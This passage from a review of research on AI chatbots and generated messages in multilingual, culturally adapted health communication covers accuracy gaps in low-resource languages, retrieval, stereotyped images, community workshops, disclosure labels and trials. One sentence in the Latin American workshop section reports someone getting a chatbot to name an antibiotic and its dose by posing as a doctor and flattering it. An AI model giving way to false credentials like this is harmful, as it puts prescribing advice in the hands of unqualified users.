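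Results in Arabic are more worrying. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 46 questions about managing diabetes medicines during the fast. About 77% of answers in each language fully matched the guidelines, but 19 of 138 answers in Arabic and 11 of 138 (8%) in English contained harmful or contradictory advice. The difference in safety between the languages was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064), but even the English rate would be too high for an agency's service.

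### Swahili and Zulu

The widest gaps appear in languages with less text online. *HealMed* (2026) is a test of 1,000 matched medical items in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. On the multiple-choice and reasoning items, the 14 models tested scored an average of 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

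The average conceals a split between proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. These are some of the scores on one set of 75 exam questions:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 92% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 84% | 67% | 31% |
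| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 85% | 51% | 20% |

Qwen's Zulu score is about what guessing would give. An agency might choose an open model to save money or keep people's questions on its own servers, and testing it only in English would reveal little of this weakness. The open models in the table are older than the proprietary ones, so newer open models may do better. All three models trained specially for medicine also did much worse in the low-resource languages.

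The HealMed team also asked ten models open questions. GPT-5.4 did as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, but across all ten models, 50% of Swahili answers and 64% of Zulu answers had problems with medical terms. An LLM scored the answers. The team compared its scores with those of human experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, not in Swahili or Zulu, and the LLM and the experts barely agreed in Japanese.

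Even when questions are matched across languages, a poor translation can distort the results by making a question harder or easier. The experts changed only 1.1% of the words in the Zulu items, but scores on the multiple-choice and reasoning tests moved by an average of 5.8 points, up or down. Some of that change may be due to chance, since each set had only 75 or 150 questions. A translated question may also differ from what a Zulu speaker would ask.

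### When the topic matters more than the language

In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) asked seven models to judge whether health claims were true. One test used 1,975 nutrition and health claims authorised by British or EU regulators, presented in 21 languages. GPT-4o-mini translated the non-English versions. Accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian.

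All of those claims were true, so a model that approved every claim would have scored 100%. Models may have scored lower in Persian because they were more sceptical in that language, which could be useful when a claim is false, but the test cannot show whether this was the reason.

The other test used 9,088 true and false claims, all in English. The best models were wrong about 28% of the time and the weakest about 44%. Most of the claims were true, so answering "true" every time would have produced fewer errors than the weakest models made. Models did best on claims about COVID-19 and on text from the CDC and Fox News, and worst on general health and on abstracts from Nature's website. Garg and Fetzer suggest that short statements such as "The CDC says" are easier to judge than long, hedged sentences about research.

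They consider these differences at least as large as those between languages. The two tests are hard to compare because one varied only the language and the other only the topic and source. Most of the seven models were also small, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Still, the result is a reason not to approve a chatbot for outbreak questions just because it did well on nutrition.

### Answering from approved documents

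An agency can try to control the facts in AI answers with retrieval-augmented generation, the method WHO used for S.A.R.A.H. The software usually finds the approved passages by comparing their embeddings with that of the question. If the agency changes its quarantine rule from 21 days to 14, it can replace the source document without retraining the model. Staff can also trace an answer to the passage it came from.

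This method cannot supply what the documents leave out. If none of them mentions pork gelatine, a parent who asks about it gets either a refusal or an answer drawn from the model's training. The search may also miss the right passage, especially when the question is in Somali and the documents are in English. The LLM still writes the reply, so it can misread a correct passage or explain it in poor Somali.

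Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, measured the effect of retrieval in six languages. They used 125 medical exam questions instead of an agency's documents, and nine open models. The table gives average accuracy in four of the languages, with all the retrieved material in English:

| Language | No documents | Curated medical sources | Web pages |
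|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Spanish | 69.4% | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Basque | 55.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

Retrieval helped most in the languages where the models were weakest. The gap between English and Kazakh fell from 18 points to 13 with curated sources and to 9 with web pages. Of the sources tested, the curated ones were the most like an agency's library. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that combining documents in English with documents in the user's language worked best for Basque and Kazakh.

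They also warn that retrieval can make large models worse. In the results above, retrieved web pages lowered the score of the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, from 84.0% to 82.4% in English but raised it by 12 points in both Basque and Kazakh. An agency that tested retrieval only in English might reject it even though it helps users of other languages.

Wu and colleagues tested retrieval on questions that the chatbots had first answered wrongly, giving them passages that a reviewer had picked from Google results. The chatbots corrected 71 of 180 errors with these passages, and 87 when asked to reason step by step without them. The researchers did not repeat the test on questions the chatbots had answered correctly, so they could not tell how many correct answers retrieval would have made wrong.

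The polio chatbot *AFP assistant* searches documents indexed in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and English, so a question in Afaan Oromo can match a passage in the same language. *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment* reports a test of a chatbot's search on 50 questions, in which 88% of the passages returned were relevant. GPT-4o mini wrote that chatbot's answers and also graded them 4.3 out of 5 for factual correctness, which is less convincing than a clinician's grade would be.

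### Languages without tests

None of these comparisons tested answers in Somali, Haitian Creole, Hmong, Tigrinya or any Indigenous language of the Americas. Garg and Fetzer chose languages mainly by how common they are on the web, which leaves out most of those in which models are likely to be weakest. They cite a review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in health, 95% of which were in English.

Research on detecting false health claims is also biased toward English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on the subject, 72% of which used only English. The study itself tests small models in Bangla, but these models check existing text for misinformation instead of answering questions.

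Good results in one low-resource language are a poor guide to results in another. Llama 3.3 answered 67% of the exam questions correctly in Swahili and 31% in Zulu, although both are Bantu languages. Neither score would help an agency predict how the model would do in Somali.

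## AI messages compared with human ones for cultural fit

A health message can be accurate and grammatical and still sound as if an outsider wrote it. Few studies have compared how well AI and human messages suit an audience, and neither kind is clearly better. AI drafts can contain a lot of cultural detail, some of it wrong, while official messages often contain very little. In the two most direct comparisons, the judges were researchers in one and mostly students in the other.

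### Slang and farming metaphors in Nigeria and Kenya

In *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, Addie and McNealy compared 120 messages about vaccine hesitancy and maternal health in Nigeria and Kenya. Health ministries and local organisations produced 80 of them, and the other 40 came from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., WHO's generative prototype. The researchers examined whose knowledge each message relied on, how it dealt with gender, and whether its storytelling was local.

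The AI messages had more cultural references than the official ones, but these were often shallow and sometimes wrong. Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, an account of the study for general readers, describes an AI-generated social media post for young Kenyans that used local slang and the phrase "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" to counter the fear that vaccination affects fertility. The post addresses a real reason for refusing a vaccine, as deep adaptation requires, but its style felt "off" to the research team, like an algorithm trying to sound cool about reproductive health. Other AI messages used farming metaphors, which may work in a village but put off readers in Nairobi or Lagos.

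The official materials were more accurate, but they tended to use clinical language and included little community knowledge. Nearly all the messages from both sources treated people as recipients of expert advice rather than participants in decisions about their own health. LLMs may have learned this approach from official leaflets.

The two AI systems had different faults. Addie and McNealy (2025), in *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging*, describe S.A.R.A.H.'s messages as medically precise but flat and formulaic, and ChatGPT's as livelier but sometimes culturally wrong. S.A.R.A.H. also gave incomplete replies and sometimes needed a reset. The comparison may be unfair to S.A.R.A.H., because WHO did not build it to cover vaccines or pregnancy. The article also describes S.A.R.A.H. as limited to "scripted interactions", although an LLM composed its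 replies.

A content analysis can show what a message contains but not how its audience would react to it. Nobody asked young Kenyans, for example, whether they found "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!" funny or embarrassing. Adding cultural references also doesn't necessarily improve a message. In the magazine trial that Kreuter and McClure reported, readers at first remembered less from the versions built on cultural values alone.

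Comparing AI messages with a ministry's leaflets is uneven because several editors have usually revised a leaflet, while an AI message may be a first draft. The forty messages from two systems also depend heavily on the researchers' prompts, and a prompt with more local information might have produced better ones.

### Billboards in the Emirates

Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, tested road safety messages for billboards in the United Arab Emirates. Three of the researchers wrote 15 messages each, and the team chose 15 of the 45. GPT-4 wrote 15, and the team used them all. A native speaker translated the messages into Arabic. In an online survey, 186 people rated all 30 messages, shown in English and Arabic on a picture of a billboard, without knowing who or what had written them.

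| Measure | Human messages | GPT-4 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.89 |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.04 |
| Spread of clarity scores (standard deviation) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Spread of quality scores (standard deviation) | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Positive tone (−1 to 1) | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Years of schooling needed to read the English | 4.5 | 5.8 |

The difference in clarity is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, and the difference in quality is not significant (p = 0.38). The human writers also had an advantage, because the team discarded two-thirds of the human drafts and none of GPT-4's. An agency using GPT-4 could as easily ask for 45 messages and choose from them.

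A person translated GPT-4's messages, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 writes good Arabic. A skilled translator may also have improved phrases that sounded foreign.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that the human messages were clearer because they contained local idioms and more emotion. That is possible, but they did not test it. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4's English was slightly harder to read, although with only 15 messages in each group, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

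Survey respondents rated whether the message was easy to understand and whether its content and quality were designed to promote safe driving. Neither question was about culture, so a billboard could score 5 on both and still seem foreign. The ratings therefore don't support the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4 has absorbed enough cultural knowledge to address multicultural audiences.

The most useful result for an agency may be that GPT-4's messages varied less. If the clarity scores follow a bell curve, the best of 15 human messages would score about 4.6 and the best of GPT-4's about 4.1, while the worst would score about 3.6 for humans and 3.7 for GPT-4. An agency that can test drafts on an audience and publish only the best one would therefore gain a lot from human writers, at least if they are as good as these. An agency that publishes its first draft would be slightly less likely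 to put out a weak message if it used GPT-4.

Aiming some of the messages at migrant workers, young drivers or women drivers made no significant difference. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to the generally weak effects of targeting, especially in billboard-length text. The sample is another likely reason. The team recruited mainly through universities, and the raters, 127 women and 49 men, were 22 years old on average. Half were Emirati and the rest came from other Arabic-speaking populations. Few can have been migrant labourers, so the survey could hardly show whether messages for them worked. It also missed the country's many South Asian residents, for whom Arabic and English may both be second languages.

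### What a model assumes about a group

If an agency asks an LLM for a poster "for Somali parents" and tells it little else about the audience, the model has to rely on what its training text most often associates with Somali parents, and outsiders may have written much of that text. Some of those associations will be false. Others will be true of many Somali parents, but the model may write as if they were true of all of them.

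If 60% of the parents in a community worry mainly about autism and 40% about fever after the injection, a model that always picks the most likely worry will write every post about autism. Each post looks reasonable by itself, but none of them addresses the main worry of the other 40%.

Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, found this kind of narrowing in answers to survey questions. They put 42 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. They asked each question 100 times and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents. On average, a model's most frequent answer to a question made up more than 80% of its replies.

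One question was whether a government should put health spending or tax cuts first. Among Chinese respondents, 60% chose health spending. When the researchers put the question to the language models in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 chose health spending 72% of the time and Qwen 3 chose it every time.

Gao and colleagues measured the match with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance:

score = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

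P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the distribution of the model's, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Calculating KL(P‖M) involves dividing each share in P by the matching share in M, taking the base-2 logarithm, multiplying by the share in P, and adding up the results. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 0 means they don't overlap.

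For Qwen on the spending question, P is (0.6, 0.4), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.8, 0.2), which gives a score of about 0.51. DeepSeek scores about 0.89. Qwen scored badly because it gave the majority's answer every time, although 40% chose the other answer.

The main test named no group, so it measured the models' default answers. When asked in English, GPT-5 matched internet users (0.63) better than non-users (0.58), and people with a university education (0.65) better than those without (0.58). These gaps are modest, but the weaker matches are with people whom agencies already struggle to reach. A prompt that names no culture, like the PHCC's sample prompt, leaves these defaults in place.

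Naming a group in the prompt brought GPT-5's answers closer to that group's own. For Lebanese women over 50, the match score rose from 0.32 for the default answers to 0.66 when the prompt described such a woman. The match also improved for the other two groups tested, American men under 50 and highly educated Germans. The study is therefore not evidence that naming a group makes a model stereotype.

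But a score of 0.66 doesn't rule out stereotyping. On a yes-or-no question where 80% of a group agree, a model that gave the majority answer every time would score about 0.67. GPT-5 could have reached 0.66 by giving the same answers for all Lebanese women over 50.

The results may not apply to posters, because choosing an answer in a survey is a different task from writing a message. Gao and colleagues also use many survey questions about general values, such as trust and family, as stand-ins for attitudes to health. It is unclear which model versions they tested, since they give May 2024 as the access date but list training data that runs to the end of 2024.

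A sensible precaution is to give the model more than a name, for example where parents live, what they told clinic staff, and which objection the message should answer. The cultural knowledge then comes from people who know the community, and the model only has to write it up.

### Pictures of patients and poor communities

Stereotypes are easier to see in pictures. For *The elephant in the room* (2024), Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa". One picture showed an elephant as the doctor, supervising the children, and another reproduced the "white saviour" scene familiar from charity advertising.

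Alenichev and colleagues trace such pictures to the films, tourist websites and charity appeals that have long presented Africa as a place of wildlife and misery. People made those images without AI. In 2014, for example, Delta Airlines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes.

Two pictures from a five-word prompt show that this can happen, but not how often. *AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery* notes that earlier research had looked only at images from simple prompts, not detailed instructions. An agency designer would also reject the elephant, but would be more likely to accept a picture in which every patient looks poor and helpless, because it resembles many real campaign photographs.

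Respondents in *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, including people with depression, found the AI images more stereotypical than the human-made media images and more likely to reproduce the stigma of social exclusion. Both kinds reproduced stereotypes, so switching back to stock photographs would not solve the problem.

Health and aid organisations already use AI-generated images. Alenichev and colleagues name WHO, Amnesty International, Plan International and Charity Right as examples. They say the images are attractive because a photo shoot can cost thousands of dollars and take days to organise, whereas an AI image takes minutes and needs nobody's consent. In a Guardian investigation, *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, Down (2025) reported that large numbers of synthetic pictures of extreme poverty and of survivors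 of sexual violence were appearing on stock photo sites. Critics use the term "poverty porn" for pictures that use suffering to attract attention and money, and Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the AI version "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*. According to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, Alenichev had collected more than 100 synthetic images from charity campaigns, including a Plan International campaign against child marriage.

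The argument from consent is partly right, because a synthetic picture of a child bride does not expose a real girl to her neighbours. But asking for consent also gives the people in a photograph some control over how the world sees them, and an AI picture can portray a community without anyone from it having a say.

Critics disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. Health Action International, the group that asked WHO to take S.A.R.A.H. down, accepts that shrinking budgets could justify using AI, but objects to campaigns that repeat old stereotypes. Reda Sadki, who works in global health, argues that the problem is the sector's "colonial mindset" and that organisations must not use the software as an excuse. Alenichev and colleagues largely agree with him. They regard cleaning up the training data as a short-term comfort and would prefer investment in local photojournalism. An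 agency can follow that advice by hiring a photographer from the community it wants to reach, although avoiding such costs is what made AI attractive.

The public may also object. The report *Artificial Authenticity* analysed 171 AI images and more than 400 public comments on campaigns by 17 organisations, including WHO. It warns that such images could break the trust between charities and the public, according to the University of East Anglia. However, people who comment on a campaign aren't typical of those who see it, and their comments don't show whether anyone stopped donating. Much of the criticism also concerns appeals to donors, so it may not predict how a mother in Kenya would react to an AI-generated family on a clinic poster.

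### Selecting messages instead of generating them

AI can also find messages that people have already written. *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States* (Chan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers HIV prevention and testing messages for men who have sex with men. A post by a member of the audience may have the right slang because its author talks that way.

The system collected more than 180,000 tweets a day on average, through keyword searches and from 363 accounts of researchers, doctors and health organisations. A classifier then scored each tweet for "actionability", roughly whether it tells readers what they can do or what others are doing. For example, "This is how you use a condom", with a link to a video, counts as actionable, but "Condoms are safe" does not. The classifier was a small neural network of a kind that predates LLMs. Research assistants labelled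 13,314 tweets to train it. Only 607 of these were actionable, so finding such posts by hand would be slow.

Filters removed tweets about women, other countries and specific places in the US. The system ranked the rest by actionability, used the number of likes to break ties, and kept the top 200. One of the researchers then reviewed the list and removed posts that were explicit, profane or about local events, along with any that contradicted CDC advice. For example, the researcher would keep a post recommending condoms together with PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV, but remove one recommending abstinence because "it's free".

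In an online experiment, 260 gay and bisexual men each rated 36 tweets. Twelve were random tweets about HIV, 12 were selected by a classifier, and 12 were selected by the classifier and then vetted by a researcher. The men rated the classifier's selections higher than the random tweets on all six measures, including personal relevance and willingness to share. They rated the vetted tweets higher still on most measures. But random tweets about HIV are easy to outperform, and the experiment included no messages written by a health department or an LLM.

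The field experiment tested whether agencies would use the messages. Nineteen health departments and community organisations, covering 42 counties, received about 30 recommended messages a day for eight weeks. About half the messages had been selected and vetted and the rest were controls, but the agencies did not know which were which.

| Outcome | Selected and vetted | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Different messages recommended | 5,154 | 4,997 |
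| Times agencies posted one | 273 | 39 |
| Likes | 143 | 37 |
| Reshares | 85 | 14 |
| Replies | 11 | 0 |
| Quotes | 2 | 2 |
| Total reactions per post | 0.88 | 1.36 |

The odds that an agency would post a message were about seven times as high for the selected messages as for the controls. Once posted, the selected messages drew fewer reactions per post than the controls, although the difference was not statistically significant. These field results don't show that the method suited the community, although it clearly suited the agencies' staff.

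It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the result. Both the classifier and a human vetter had screened the selected messages. Chan and colleagues describe the controls as drawn at random from the rest of the same daily top 200, so some may have been posts the vetter had rejected for profanity or for advertising an event in another city. An agency would avoid such posts regardless of their actionability score.

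The 19 agencies were each supposed to share at least five messages a week for eight weeks, or at least 760 in total, but they shared only 312. Two dropped out because of staffing problems, and two posted nothing. Still, the share of agencies that reported posting about HIV more than once a week rose from 42% to 68%, which matters for small health departments with nobody to write posts.

Nobody measured whether more men took an HIV test. Dolores Albarracín, who led the project, says so in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* and describes a randomised trial with Philadelphia residents as the next step. In a related experiment in that city, *An AI-Assisted Tailoring of Actionable HIV/HCV and Substance Use Treatment Messages*, 100 people who use drugs rated messages chosen with an adapted version of the tool. They scored these 3.11 out of 4 for actionability,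 against 2.82 for controls. The adapted tool also added details of local services, which may account for some of the difference.

Selecting existing posts has weaknesses that generating new messages does not. Selection can only find what people have posted, and in a language with few speakers there may be few good posts about measles and many bad ones. Sorting by likes favours opinions that are already popular. The classifier was trained on tweets from 2010 to 2018, so it may miss newer slang and newer ways of preventing HIV. Many of the source accounts also belonged to experts and institutions, so "community" is a loose description.

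*AI Used for Real-Time Selection of Actionable Messages*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that the researchers insist on human vetting as a safeguard against harmful content and misinformation. Their vetter was a researcher, who could check a post against CDC advice but was not necessarily the right person to judge how it would sound to the men it was for.

Agencies can also combine community-written messages with AI-generated ones. For *HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, researchers started with about 300 messages that an earlier project had developed with a youth working group. A new working group and a substance use specialist revised them in 2024, and the team used an AI tool to generate more. The tool therefore had examples that young people had already corrected, which gave it much more guidance than the words "homeless youth" alone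 would have.

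## What the intended audiences say

Before writing a message or building a chatbot, an agency can ask people what would put them off. Interviews and workshops turn up objections that accuracy tests would miss, such as a fear that a clinic will pass names to the immigration authorities. These methods can't show how common an objection is, or how many people would act differently if the agency dealt with it.

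### Eight workshops with Latin Americans

*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) draws on eight workshops held in Peru, Argentina, London and Cardiff in May and June 2024. The 108 participants were 50 members of the public, 47 health and computing professionals, and a mixed pilot group of 11. Local researchers, community groups and health workers recruited most of them.

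Small groups first looked at line drawings of people talking and made up a story about a health problem. This let them draw on their own lives without revealing anything private. Each group then chatted with GPT-3.5, which played a character from the group's story, and discussed what a health chatbot should and shouldn't do.

The chatbot's advice was more likely to fail because of how people live and how clinics treat them than because of language. Participants in Argentina noticed that it handled local slang, including *chongueo*, a word for casual sex. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of sound advice that would fail in each case.

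| What participants described | Advice that would fail |
|---|---|
| Clinics in Lima turn away older people who come without an adult child | "Go to your nearest clinic" |
| In Huancayo, in the Andes, young wives live with in-laws who think babies should be born at home | A leaflet addressed only to the pregnant woman |
| Criminals extort money from pharmacies in Ecuador and steal supplies | "Ask your pharmacist" |
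| Criminals in Lima pose as health workers | "A health worker will visit you this week" |
| Diets vary from one country to the next | A standard healthy meal plan |

Participants mentioned money most often as an obstacle to getting care, followed by distance. One group's character, José, had never learned that clinic patients are expected to queue, make an appointment and bring documents. Participants also talked about grandmothers who treat illness with herbs or by passing an egg over the body.

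Peters and colleagues argue that chatbots are designed for one person at a time, while many of these families make health decisions together, which is a good reason to write for the mother-in-law as well as the mother. But women in Huancayo described husbands and in-laws who stop women from going to the clinic, particularly if the clinicians are men. A chatbot that always suggested talking to the family would help some women and make things worse for others.

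Agencies can check for these mismatches, but the workshops did not show a chatbot producing them. Most came from stories participants told before anyone mentioned chatbots, and GPT-3.5 was playing a character rather than giving advice. Some also came from very few people, since only six members of the public attended in Huancayo.

Some participants insisted that a chatbot should never diagnose, prescribe, exploit patients' data or pretend to be human. Others feared that clinics would use it to replace staff. One professional in Córdoba had got a chatbot to name an antibiotic by claiming to be a doctor, and then to give the dose after some flattery.

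### Fourteen navigators and the families they help

Professionals in Córdoba also expected patients to be more honest with a computer than with a doctor. That may depend on what the computer asks for. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 "patient navigators" in the United States, who interpret for Spanish-speaking patients with limited English, go with them to appointments and help with paperwork. The navigators thought most of their clients would tell an AI system their symptoms but would hesitate to give a phone number or address or to log in to an account.

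The hour-long interviews used six short comic strips, including one in which an AI translator gets an idiom wrong. The researchers interviewed navigators rather than patients because they did not want to take information from a vulnerable group and give little back, but this makes the patients' views second-hand. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that navigators may also have reasons to stress what only a person can do.

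Some Guatemalan families speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al but ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to get. An agency that counts requests for each language would therefore underestimate the need for Q'anjob'al.

One navigator made a flyer for Guatemalan families who read little, with pictures and a QR code that played the information aloud in Q'anjob'al. Many of the families didn't know how to use a QR code, so they would not have heard the information however good the translation was.

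Some clients could not afford a phone that ran current apps, and many of one navigator's adult clients used flip phones or landlines. Families in trailer parks had to go outside for a better signal.

Patients who respect a doctor's authority may not say when they haven't understood. Navigators described patients who nodded through an appointment and said afterwards that they hadn't followed it. Parents who shared a bed with their baby told the doctor they used a crib because they knew that was the expected answer. A navigator who knew them could ask how they could share a bed more safely. A chatbot would have to raise the subject without making the parents feel judged.

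Many clients were undocumented, and their fear of the authorities extended well beyond technology. Some families refused to get a driving licence because it would put them "in the system", although they knew the risks of driving without one. But one navigator said the families he worked with rarely thought about data privacy, since most could not read well even in Spanish.

Minneapolis residents who were afraid to leave home during the immigration crackdown might also be too afraid to use a health chatbot, even though it could reach them there. Huang and colleagues recommend familiar channels such as text messages and WhatsApp, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding about phone numbers, because both channels normally reveal the user's number to the agency. They also suggest small models that run on the phone itself, so that questions never leave it. This would protect privacy and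 work without the internet, but it may need a better phone than many of these clients own.

In a policy article, *Advancing Global Nursing Policy*, Cheong and Kubota (2026) warn that an employer or the authorities could obtain what a migrant worker tells a health chatbot. A live-in domestic worker who asks about pregnancy could then lose both her job and her home. Cheong and Kubota want rules on what data a service may collect, how long it may keep them and when it must delete them.

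### A survey in five African countries

A survey can count opinions, but the count is useful only if the people who answer resemble the people an agency wants to reach. Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025), in *Nteasee*, surveyed 672 adults online in November 2023: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa, and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which makes health AI. The respondents were enthusiastic about AI in health, with reservations:

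| Opinion | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Likely to trust a health intervention that used AI | 74–78% |
| At least moderately concerned about AI in health | 47% |
| AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense | 66% |
| Would use a tool known to be less accurate for some group | 33% |

The survey was only in English. Respondents needed a high-school diploma and some familiarity with AI, and had to say that they could read complex technical English "very well". These requirements excluded people such as mothers who text their questions in Swahili from basic phones. About 70% of respondents had a university degree. The stated margin of error, 3 to 4 percentage points, covers random sampling error but not the bias from selecting respondents this way.

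The team also interviewed 50 experts from 17 countries, who talked much more about mistrust and the legacy of colonialism than the public did. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not assume the public shares the experts' worries. That conclusion may hold for educated English speakers who already know about AI. Some of the difference may also come from the method, since the experts talked for at least 90 minutes while the public mostly ticked boxes.

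Respondents also read a chatbot's reply to someone describing symptoms, and 61% judged it fully accurate. They were not medical experts, so this measures how convincing the reply was.

One result depends less on who took part, because the researchers split respondents at random. They described a project to collect health data for AI tools, and told half the respondents that a local organisation ran it and the other half that an international one did. Of those told it was local, 46% worried a lot about privacy, compared with 56% of those told it was international. This gives agencies a reason to put a local clinic's name on a service if the clinic really runs it.

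### What happens when a message carries an AI label

An agency that names the sender must also decide whether to mention the AI. Researchers measure the effect of mentioning it by showing people the same text and changing only what they say about its author.

*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 142 young adults rated 30 anti-vaping messages, half of them tweets and half written by Bloom, an early open LLM. Without labels, the AI messages averaged 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18. With accurate labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. The labels significantly narrowed the gap, but neither score changed significantly by itself. In a follow-up with 183 adults, labels made people with average attitudes to AI pick fewer AI messages among their five favourites.

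In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 US adults four real Instagram posts from the CDC, on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Some people saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, which was untrue as far as the researchers knew. The posts' credibility was high to begin with, and the label lowered it by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. "Edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI".

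People who saw a label also learned less. The study reports a 17% loss, but that figure is the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got 79% of the questions right on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%, a difference of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight. Labels made no difference to how often people clicked for more information, which was the only behaviour measured.

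In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults short texts about nutrition written by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a line below the text named ChatGPT as the author. The line had no significant effect on trust, interest or intention to follow the advice, but most of these readers apparently didn't notice it, as only 135 could later name AI as the source. People with more education were more likely to notice. A small label may therefore be least likely to inform the people whom agencies already struggle to reach.

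People also tend to leave out the label when they pass a message on. König and colleagues asked participants to retell the advice in a WhatsApp message to a friend, and only 17 of the 569 who wrote one mentioned AI.

The penalty looks larger when all participants have noticed the source and AI is compared with a health professional. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and excluded anyone who could not identify the source. The same advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. Advice that went against common sense lost about as much credibility, whoever gave it. In Germany, *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* (Beckmann, Link and Bachl) likewise found that people rated experts' arguments for the flu vaccine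 above an AI's, especially when they knew who had written them.

People who distrusted doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18). This finding may not apply to a community with its own reasons for distrust. The sample was 14% Black and 13% Hispanic, but Landrum and colleagues do not report results by ethnicity.

In other experiments, AI labels had little or no negative effect. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (2025), labels made no significant difference to young people's ratings. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for messages about public policy, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels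 made online content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

In a more worrying Chinese experiment, Lin and Zhang showed people accurate and false posts about food safety and disease in the style of the social network Weibo. Labelling the posts as AI-generated lowered trust in the accurate ones and raised it in the false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Readers may mistake the label for a clue to whether a post is true.

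### Whether to label

The measured harm from labelling messages as AI-generated is mostly small, but it still matters if a label causes people to learn less about antibiotics. Long and colleagues point out that not disclosing the use of AI would work best in the short term if nobody found out, though they call this ethically questionable.

They also showed one group the CDC posts without a label, then told them that, according to news reports, the agency had used AI and decided not to disclose it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen the label from the start, whose trust in the CDC had not fallen. A public agency that hides its use of AI risks losing the trust it needs for later messages, and it can hardly count on secrecy because its staff know how they write and journalists can ask.

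The honesty argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers. Cheong and Kubota argue that users should know when they are talking to AI and understand the limits of its advice, and some workshop participants in Latin America demanded the same. With a live chatbot, knowing this affects what people do next, since a woman who thinks a nurse is answering may wait for the nurse to notice an emergency.

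However, an AI label doesn't make anyone accountable. WHO told people that S.A.R.A.H. was AI but disclaimed responsibility for its answers. A more useful notice would be in the reader's language, name the person who checked the text and give a phone number for reporting mistakes. It might also reduce trust less. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared once people learned that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. The label that Long and colleagues used, "This message was edited by AI", had no such benefit. An agency would probably need to explain what the AI did, and should test the wording with the people it wants to reach.

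## Randomised trials of effects on vaccination and intentions

Randomised trials can show whether people act on a message, which interviews and ratings cannot. Chance decides who gets the message, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to it. In one large Chinese trial, a generative chatbot led more parents to book a vaccination for their daughters, though very few girls had the injection before the trial ended. In another trial, a chatbot did no better than government web pages. None of the trials compares a culturally adapted AI message with an unadapted version of the same message.

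### What tailoring achieved before LLMs

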